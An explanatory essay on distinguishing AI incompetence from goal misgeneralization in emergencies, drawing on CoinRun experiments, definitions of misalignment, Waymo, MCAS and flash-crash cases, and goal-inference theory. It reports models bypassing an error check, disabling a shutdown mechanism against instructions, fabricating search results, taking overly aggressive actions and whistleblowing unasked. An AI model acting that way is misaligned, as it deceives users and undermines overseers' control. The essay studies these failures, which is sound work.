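# Telling incompetence from pursuit of unintended goals in AI behavior during a crisis

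## Two ways an AI system can fail in an emergency

An AI system that worked well in ordinary times may behave badly in a flood, a blackout or a pandemic for either of two reasons. It may be incompetent, still working toward what its operators want but no longer able to make sense of its surroundings or act well in them. Or it may be skilfully pursuing a goal that nobody intended but that its training happened to reward. Either way the same people may go without help, but the repairs differ. The responders, who must decide what to do about the system during the emergency, may not know which problem they face.

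Researchers use the term "capability failure" for a breakdown of skill or perception under new conditions, and "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps its skills in those conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers or operators intended.

### Distribution shift

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training. Engineers run the system through many examples or simulated situations, score the results, and adjust the system to score higher. No training set covers every situation a system might encounter. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it now works in. Small shifts happen all the time, but a crisis tends to cause a large one, quickly and in many respects at once.

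Every training set has features that never vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples that there is no pandemic under way, there is no major world war, and clean water is cheap in developed countries. A system can come to depend on such a feature without anyone noticing, since no training example shows what happens when it changes. A crisis usually changes at least one of these features. The paper describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before COVID-19 to arrange a woman's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, it keeps booking restaurants, even though it has the information that she now prefers video calls.

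San Francisco has supplied two real cases, both involving Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The cars were in an unfamiliar situation because of the number of dark signals, not the signals themselves. This is the company's own explanation, and the news report confirms that cars stalled but not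 why.

Then on 18 November 2026, a storm flooded some of the city's streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through and held up traffic, and that Waymo paused its service. Nothing in these accounts suggests a wrong goal. The systems, or the human support around them, seem to have lacked the ability to cope.

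### The CoinRun experiment

By 2019 researchers had distinguished in theory between failures of skill and failures of goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Karl Cobbe and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right without touching the fixed and moving obstacles in between, which kill it. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

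Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, the program that controls the character, by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The agent received only the pixels on the screen as input and trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, so the scoring was correct. But the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level.

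In testing, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned a proxy goal, an objective that matched the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. To identify the proxy, the researchers built levels with an end wall the character could walk through. An agent drawn to the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the same program that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest value to standing at the wall, so two parts of one system had learned different proxies.

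In a conference talk on the experiment, Langosco and colleagues describe a comparison case in which they kept the task the same but changed the contrast of the images the agent saw. They present the result as a capability failure, in which the agent's skill does not carry over to the altered images. They give no failure rate in the talk, so this case serves as an illustration, and most of the evidence comes from the test with the moved coin.

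"Ran past the coin" also needs some care. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and an agent with no interest in it will hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. On its own that number might suggest an agent that wants the coin and is only moderately good at reaching it. But a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's better record at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner check by making the coin invisible. Their agent scored almost the same with a coin it could not see, which is strong evidence that the visible coin had hardly been steering it. (Langosco and colleagues did find that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would, so the coin's pull may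 not have been exactly zero.)

Shah and colleagues also produced both failures in a single agent, which makes the comparison easier to trust. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not initially know. In training, a partner that knows the order often goes ahead, and following the partner works. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view intact but swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent expertly followed that partner around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties. It could observe its own past rewards throughout, so it had access to evidence that something had gone wrong.

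Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while following the bad partner led to a heavily negative score. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, which is a large part of why researchers distinguish the two failures. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization, and describes alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as an open scientific problem.

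One of the lesser-known experiments by Langosco and colleagues is closer to what happens in a disaster, because emergencies often change what is scarce. An agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always right. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. Nothing unfamiliar appeared on the screen, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including the half it could never use, before it opened the last chests.

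These are small, artificial worlds, and the researchers built most of them to bring the failure out, so they provide little evidence of how common it is. Brown and Young (2026) were more systematic in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, though they still used toy mazes. They trained 108 agents to seek one or two kinds of object, then put each agent into 276 test environments that offered a choice between two objects, mostly in pairings that training had not covered. A simple ranking of objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage that rewarded something else. So an agent under new conditions may fall back on a fairly stable preference that nobody chose and that can't necessarily be identified from its most recent training.

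### When training cannot separate two goals

Moving the coin is an example of what Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a proxy-distinguishing shift. In this kind of shift, situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one are rare in training but common after deployment.

Their definition starts by sorting situations. A situation is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. A coin at the end of the level gives such a situation, because no amount of practice there penalizes an agent for caring only about the end. A situation is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable result on the intended goal. Now let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training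 and β their share in deployment. A proxy-distinguishing shift is one in which

0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1,

with all remaining situations non-distinguishing. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1.

A simple example shows why a small α matters. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one training situation in 1,000 separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most a thousandth of its average score. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within a hundredth of the best score, it can stop at this agent. Now suppose that in deployment nine situations in ten separate the goals, and the agent loses more than half the available score in each. It then falls more than 0.45 short on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some agent passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly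 in deployment, and falls more than β times C short of the best result there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training environments that leave the goal ambiguous. Both results show that the failure can happen. How likely it is depends on which goals a given system learns more easily, which the proofs don't address.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on randomly drawn mazes, goal misgeneralization persisted in two of their three environments until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had earlier seen a great improvement in CoinRun when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. These results don't establish a general threshold, but the remedy is fairly clear. Training should include situations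 where the two goals lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search for such situations by favoring training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This worked better than random sampling but still failed in some cases, particularly when mazes that distinguished the goals were very rare or absent. Developers of a system that will face floods therefore need to think of including floods in its simulations.

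Several systems may also face unfamiliar conditions at once. In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an unrecoverable AI catastrophe would probably come during a "period of heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few automated systems to malfunction. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems away from their training conditions, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. The scenario isn't based on an experiment, and it assumes that the systems have been seeking influence all along and stop cooperating once the crisis changes their incentives, which is much more than CoinRun demonstrates. But Christiano's observation that the immediate consequences of such a breakdown may be hard to tell from those of an ordinary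 collapse of a complicated, brittle system doesn't depend on that assumption.

### An invented example: the flood dispatcher

In a hypothetical example, a city uses an AI system to dispatch ambulances. Its developers trained it only to maximize the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. On ordinary days, routes are short and ambulances plentiful, so helping every caller and maximizing that share require nearly the same decisions. Then a river floods, and the system leaves 18 of the first 20 calls from a distant district waiting.

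One possible explanation is that the dispatcher's road map is out of date and shows the district as cut off, although ambulances could still get there. Given that map, holding ambulances back for callers they can reach is a sensible way to help people. The dispatcher is pursuing the intended goal and may still be good at assigning vehicles, but it is acting on the mistaken belief that the district is unreachable.

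The other explanation is that the dispatcher has learned to protect the eight-minute figure. An ambulance that takes a long detour through a flooded area will miss the limit anyway, and while it is gone it cannot answer nearby calls that it would have reached in time. Long trips therefore lower the figure, so the dispatcher avoids them, even if it has an excellent map. Since the developers chose the eight-minute measure, this case is close to what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification, where the goal developers give a system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

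The remedies differ. If the map is wrong, responders can correct it, and the dispatcher should start sending ambulances. If the dispatcher is holding ambulances back because of the eight-minute figure, a better map won't get the calls answered, and may even help it identify more precisely which trips to avoid. Responders would then have to assign the distant calls by hand, or impose a rule that the dispatcher cannot trade off against its figure, and retrain it after the flood recedes.

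## What counts as incompetence and what counts as pursuing an unintended goal

Researchers have defined the difference between incompetence and pursuit of an unintended goal in different ways, even though an outdated map and a learned habit of protecting the eight-minute figure look like plainly different faults in the invented flood. Langosco and colleagues ask whether a system's behavior makes more sense as the pursuit of some objective or as a fixed set of reactions. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind ask whether the system knew it was going against what people wanted. These two tests classify some failures differently, so two investigators could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was incompetent or misaligned, the usual word for a system whose goals or conduct go against what people intended.

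### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues first describe goal misgeneralization as a system acting "capably" while it "appears" to optimize the wrong thing. Both words are vague, so the researchers borrow a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

That test builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can explain an object mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires, and usually one of these works better. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well just by reacting to the current position, but "it wants to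 win" still describes it far more briefly than a list of its numerical weights. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it plans or thinks.

To turn the idea into a calculation, an observer records everything the system did, which is its trajectory τ. The observer then lists the objectives R that a system might pursue, and the devices d, which are fixed rules for turning inputs into actions, possibly with some randomness. Each entry gets a weight w for how plausible it was beforehand. The observer compares two sums:

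p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · w(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · w(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing objective R would produce this trajectory, and p(τ | d) is the same probability for a device d. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a low score under the new conditions together with p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average. The calculation also ranks the objectives, giving more weight to those that better predict the trajectory.

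Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons, starting with equal odds that it was an agent or a device. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, they were more than 100 million to 1 that it was a device. Following the walls also counted as device behavior, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The test tolerates some inefficiency. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent.

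Langosco and colleagues then checked that the test separates the two failures. They took a simple maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal, and moved one or the other. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had only memorized a route, and got stuck when the start moved, got 0.0674. But a policy that solved the maze from anywhere also got 0.9999, so the test can't detect a wrong goal unless the policy also scores low on the task.

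The paper acknowledges that it is hard to choose a sensible list of objectives and that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments. They would be impractical for an ambulance service during a flood.

Emergencies pose a further difficulty because the observer in these experiments assumes that the agent knows the layout of the grid, which leaves no room for false beliefs. Suppose an observer with a correct road map applied the test to the invented dispatcher with the outdated map. The dispatcher would score badly and consistently steer ambulances away from one district, so the observer might well conclude that its objective is to avoid that district. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues does allow for agents with an imperfect model of their surroundings, but the observer then has to infer the beliefs and the goal together, and many more combinations of the two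 will fit the agent's behavior.

### What the system knew

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) present Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as the system not knowing that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. As an example of a mistake, they describe an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line by overloading it, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

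A lot depends on "knowingly", which they use very broadly. They count a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if the reason is intrinsic, meaning that the system could in principle predict it. An intrinsic reason must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

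Whether the CoinRun agent counts as misaligned depends on how "knowingly" is read. There is no reason to think that the agent knew, in the ordinary sense, what its designers wanted, so a reader who took the word at face value would say that it made a mistake. But its tendency to run to the right is in the agent and came from its training, and the DeepMind paper lists goal misgeneralization as one of two sources of misalignment. (The other is specification gaming, where a flawed reward or flawed training data encourages behavior that the designers don't want.) The agent therefore seems to count as misaligned under the paper's technical definition.

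Model forensics investigates why a model took a worrying action, either to clear the model or to establish misalignment. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts DeepMind's two terms but calls an action misaligned only if the system knew the action violated the user's intent when it took it. That standard excludes the textbook case of goal misgeneralization.

There are also disagreements in the other direction. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include decision-support systems that disproportionately rejected loan applications from minority groups. They suggest that part of the model may change its evaluation because of the applicant's protected status, which is an intrinsic reason. But the agent-or-device test would probably classify such a program as a device, because it is easy to describe as a fixed rule that turns an application into a verdict, and saying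 that it pursues an objective adds little.

Neither group need be wrong, since they want the definitions for different jobs.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to identify failures in which the system remains skilled. The DeepMind researchers sorted risks by the defences each one requires. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, does much to protect against mistakes, but a system that knowingly works against people may get around the safeguards.

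The word "misaligned" also covers a wide range of severity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that some philosophers apply it to goals and others to behavior. If it applies to any undesirable goal, a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned. Responders therefore learn little from the label until they know what the goal is and how strongly it drives the system.

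### Four questions about a failure

In practice, it helps to ask separately whether the system's beliefs were true, whether it understood its instructions, whether its skill was intact, and what it was aiming at, because any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. "Belief" here means the picture of the situation on which the system acts.

A mistaken belief can look a lot like dishonesty. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Anthropic investigated its language model Claude Opus 4.5 after the model fabricated web search results. The real results contained fake, defamatory material about the company that testers had planted. Anthropic found that the model had interpreted this material as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, and that training had taught it to ignore such attacks. The invented dispatcher, whose map was outdated,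 also acted on a mistaken belief.

Misunderstood instructions can look even worse. The same essay describes Rajamanoharan and Nanda's investigation of models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, despite instructions not to disable it. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Their behavior, which might suggest a drive for self-preservation, disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In the invented flood, a supervisor might tell the dispatcher to keep crews out of floodwater, and the dispatcher might take this to mean keeping them out of the whole district.

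The dispatcher might also have a correct map and clear instructions, but be unable to work out routes once most of its usual roads are closed. This is a capability failure in the strict sense. Poor judgement is a milder version. Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model, was asked to write a prompt that would make a weaker model better at math in general, and it often copied in material from the practice problems. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had not been trying to game the task.

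If a system's beliefs are true, its instructions clear and its skill intact, the remaining explanation for a failure is its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a good reason to distinguish unintended goals from incompetence. Some systems plan with one component that predicts outcomes and another that evaluates them. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the evaluating component is systematically biased, better predictions could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

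If people wrote down the system's aim, responders can in principle look it up, but if the system learned the aim, they have to infer it from behavior or from the model's internals, which is much harder.

### Between a mistake and a hidden goal

The four questions are not fully independent, because what training rewards can affect what a system believes. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI stock trader trained with rewards for making money and penalties for getting caught at insider trading. This training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. Such a trader may have no wish to deceive anyone, but its false belief is convenient, and giving it the facts may not correct that belief.

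I would call this a self-serving reading of evidence.

In the invented flood, an example would be a dispatcher that receives conflicting reports about a road and accepts that it is closed whenever the trip would miss the eight-minute limit. Anthropic uses the related term "biased reasoning" in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It found that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time, though it could not identify a single root cause. It still describes the behavior in the incidents as misalignment.

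A reckless system has the relevant information and is working on the task people gave it, but it gives too little weight to the danger of its methods. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks. A reckless version of the invented dispatcher might send every ambulance in the distant district to help elsewhere, despite a forecast that the road back would soon flood.

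Under DeepMind's broad definition, a reckless system and a system that has convinced itself that its conduct is fine both count as misaligned, since the cause lies in the system or its training. Under the narrower definition from model forensics, the classification depends on whether the system realized that people would object. A reckless system may well have realized this, but a system that has convinced itself has not, at least in the ordinary sense. This seems to be a weakness of the narrower definition, because training could produce a system that does a great deal of harm and never counts as misaligned.

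### Three real emergencies

The automated flight-control system MCAS, on Boeing's 737 MAX, is the clearest real case of a false belief. It was designed to push the aircraft's nose down when the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee on the crash of Lion Air flight 610 found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was miscalibrated and gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it. The crash, in October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. Another 157 died in March 2019 when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sequence.

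MCAS received no instructions that it could misinterpret, and it moved the tail surface as its designers had specified. It also didn't learn its objective, so its failure can't be goal misgeneralization. A false sensor reading triggered MCAS, and the rule engineers had written allowed a single bad sensor to trigger it repeatedly. Boeing's later redesign addressed both problems by comparing two sensors and limiting how often the system could activate.

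In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon, an automated selling program had accurate information but a flawed objective. According to a joint report that September by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large trader used the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As the market fell, high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

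It measured the volume correctly and followed its rule competently. On an ordinary day, heavy trading tends to mean that there are plenty of buyers, and a seller who keeps to a fixed share of it won't move the price much. That afternoon there was a lot of trading and not many buyers. Volume had stopped being a good stand-in for what the trader presumably cared about, much as the eight-minute figure does in the invented flood. Since people chose the target, this is goal misspecification. (The exchange where the contracts traded disputed how much this one program contributed to the crash, but the rule it followed isn't in doubt.)

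The behavior of Waymo's cars during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco is harder to classify. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of them stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

If Waymo's account is right, the cars could recognize a dark signal and had the skill to cross the intersection, but they lacked wider information about the outage. The company has since begun to supply it so that they can proceed more decisively. The cars also depended on people for confirmation checks, which Waymo had introduced out of caution early in its deployment and which had worked in smaller outages. So a car that sat waiting for an answer was doing what the company intended, and the failure was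 one of capability in the whole system of cars, software and staff. There is no sign that the cars had learned to prefer stopping. However, at a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, which outsiders would need to check its explanation of the backlog.

None of these emergencies involved a learned goal that parted from the intended one. The good evidence for that failure still comes from experiments.

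### Whether language models have goals at all

It is fairly natural to say that the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right, because it does little else. But language models write poems, fix software and argue about ethics, and their behavior can depend heavily on small details of the prompt. If they have no stable goals, there may be no answer to the question of what a model was aiming at in an emergency.

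*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this objection as serious and credits much of its discussion to the researcher Jack Lindsey. A model may be "split-brained", meaning that it holds a belief at one point in a text but not at another, or that one part of its network drives an action while another part represents the same action as bad. The underlying model may also influence the text in ways that don't reflect the assistant character it is playing.

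Thorstad also doubts that language models would misgeneralize in the way that simple agents do. An agent that has seen only one game may come to collect keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why that would be a mistake. Thorstad expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and encounter more varied situations. Thorstad is mainly disputing the argument that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, and no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to that.

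The essay answers the worry about split brains by using a less demanding definition of "motive", as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many contexts. This is Dennett's idea again, and it leaves open what is going on inside the model. The test is whether the factor correctly predicts behavior in situations that the investigators haven't yet tried.

In another experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking, the model had to set up an automatic error check for some software and then save a file. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken this shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it instead wrongly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should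 sometimes have recommended this when asked what someone else should do, but it never did.

This also partly answers Thorstad. The model gave the right advice and sometimes acted otherwise, so a model that can explain well why something would be a mistake may still do it. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the experiment, concludes that the model has a genuine disposition toward less effort. The researchers found no good evidence that it believed it was defying the user, but they could not rule this out. They could therefore identify what it was aiming at but not what it knew, and the two definitions give different results for a modern language model, as they do in CoinRun.

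Other cases are less clear. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding the problem to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this rate to 35%, a far larger drop than from any other single change, so ethical concern looks like a motive. But the rate also depended on the recipient. It was 88% for the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. The rate would presumably have varied less if the model were moved only by ethics, and the researchers suspect that the recipient's financial stake in the company mattered.

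A reader who commented on *Why did my model do that* argued that this sensitivity to context is the real finding, not noise that hides a stable disposition. On this view, investigators should ask which pattern of reasoning a situation activated and how easily a change in the situation would disrupt it. This framing is reasonable, but in practice it leads to much the same experiments, in which investigators vary the circumstances and see how the behavior changes. The word "motive" is useful when a few factors predict most of the results, and it becomes less useful as the number of factors grows.

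A system can pursue goals even if it switches between them. In one of the trials by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the observer considered only single goals for the whole journey, a device explained the triangle's path better than an agent did. Once the observer also considered goal switches, the agent explanation was better by an enormous margin. Responders have a somewhat easier task than theorists, because they only need a factor that keeps predicting the system's behavior until the emergency is over.

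### Both failures at once

A system can have both a wrong goal and poor skills. In the experiment with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues noticed that the agent was sometimes distracted by the row of collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. It spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them and left the remaining chests unopened. Its goal was faulty because it sought more keys than it could use, and its perception was also faulty because it couldn't tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

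With language models, it may be impossible to tell incompetence from pursuit of an unintended goal in a single run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of models that try to make unsuccessful work look successful, which could reflect either misalignment or a lack of ability. It suggests looking for patterns over many runs, such as whether the behavior becomes more common when the task is harder or oversight is weaker.

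The invented dispatcher could also have both faults at once. Correcting the map would then help only the callers in the distant district whom an ambulance could reach within eight minutes. The others would keep waiting, and responders who had seen the first ambulances leave might think they had solved the problem.

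## Why watching the behavior does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching behavior may never be enough to identify an agent's goal. Responders may therefore be unable to tell an outdated map from a habit of protecting the eight-minute figure, however many calls they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn what a person wants from what that person does, but their argument also applies to AI systems. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is far more than responders would know in a flood. Even then, the goal is still uncertain, and further watching adds nothing.

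### A goal and a way of planning

The argument starts from the premise that behavior is the joint product of a goal and a way of planning. The goal is a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. The planner p turns a goal into conduct, and it includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. Applying the planner to the goal gives the policy π, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation:

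p(R) = π

The observer knows the AI's behavior (π) and has to infer from it how the AI plans (p) and what it aims for (R). In the invented flood, the outdated map is part of p and the eight-minute figure is part of R. A dispatcher that aims to help every caller but plans with the old map may make the same decisions as one that aims to protect its eight-minute figure and plans with a perfect map.

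Some systems may not divide neatly into these two parts, as the doubts about language models' goals suggest. If anything, this makes the observer's task harder, because there may be no correct pair to find.

The next premise is that many pairs of planner and goal produce the same behavior. In fact, for any policy and any goal, some planner produces that policy when given that goal. One such planner outputs the policy whatever goal it receives. Behavior alone therefore rules out no goal. This proof is correct but of limited interest, because it relies on a planner that nobody would believe in.

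### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of each pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and several absurd pairs turn out to be very simple by that measure.

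The construction uses a greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate score, and a reward R_π, which gives 1 point for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. A minus sign before a planner means it pursues the opposite of the goal it receives.

  • (p_π, 0): the agent has no goal, and its planner outputs π regardless. The invented dispatcher wants nothing and just follows its rule.

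In the pair (p_g, R_π), the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does. The dispatcher leaves those 18 calls waiting because it wants to.

  • (−p_g, −R_π): the agent hates everything it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

Each of the absurd pairs reproduces π perfectly and is just π with a few lines of code around it. No pair that reproduces π can be much shorter than π, because applying p to R produces π. The absurd pairs are therefore about as short as a pair can be.

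An explanation with the goal reversed can also fit the behavior. If the true explanation is (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward, then (−p, −R) fits equally well and adds only two minus signs. Under the reversed explanation, a dispatcher that seems to help people actually wants them to go without help, but it chooses actions that defeat its own goal and so rescues them every ordinary day.

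These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. They also argue that simplicity still fails to identify the true pair if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

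The weakest step is their claim that the true pair is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones, which they offer only as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a realistic account of a person has to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the absurd ones. Human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might well use the person's real goals and biases, in which case the true pair could be the simplest.

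Even so, it would be only a few lines of code shorter than the absurd pairs, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. I think that even if the conjecture is false, this would do little to help anyone who hopes to infer goals from behavior and simplicity alone.

No responder will believe that the dispatcher hates everything it does, but the record of calls alone can't rule that out. Ruling it out also requires assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". Those who replied to their argument mostly propose sources for these assumptions, or evidence that could partly replace them.

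### Assumptions about how the system plans

One reply is to make an assumption about the planner. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behavior, usually assumes that the agent plans well apart from random noise. This rules out the absurd planners, but more than one goal can still fit the behavior.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for an agent that favors better actions according to a known formula. The observer knows the agent's policy, how the world responds to each action, and how much weight the agent gives to the future. Now choose any function v that assigns a value to each situation. The following reward produces exactly the observed behavior:

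f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here s is a situation, a is an action, T(s′|s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, γ is the weight on the future, and λ sets how random the agent's choices are. With n situations and k actions, the reward has n × k values, but the behavior fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, which leaves n free. An agent may choose an action for its own sake or because of where it leads. For example, a dispatcher that keeps an ambulance in the city center may count long trips as bad in themselves, or may value having a vehicle nearby for the next call.

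Unknown beliefs widen the gap between what an observer must infer and what behavior reveals. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns when an observer must infer an agent's goal, its beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much weight it gives the future. With 10 situations and 3 actions, their formula gives 321 unknowns, while behavior provides 20 independent facts. Economists often close much of this gap by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the facts. In the invented flood, that assumption would rule out the outdated map as an explanation before anyone examined the calls.

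*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) demonstrates the resulting error. The researchers simulated users who acted sensibly given a wrong idea of how their actions affected the world. A standard method that assumed the users had the right idea inferred the wrong goals. The researchers inferred goals more accurately when they first watched users perform tasks with known goals, inferred the users' beliefs from those tasks, and then used those beliefs to infer their goals on new tasks. In a study with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, beliefs inferred this way explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

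This method is also ambiguous, because several sets of beliefs often fit the behavior equally well. With only one known task, the observer could conclude that the user expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues used several tasks to prevent this, and also tried assuming that the user's beliefs were fairly close to reality.

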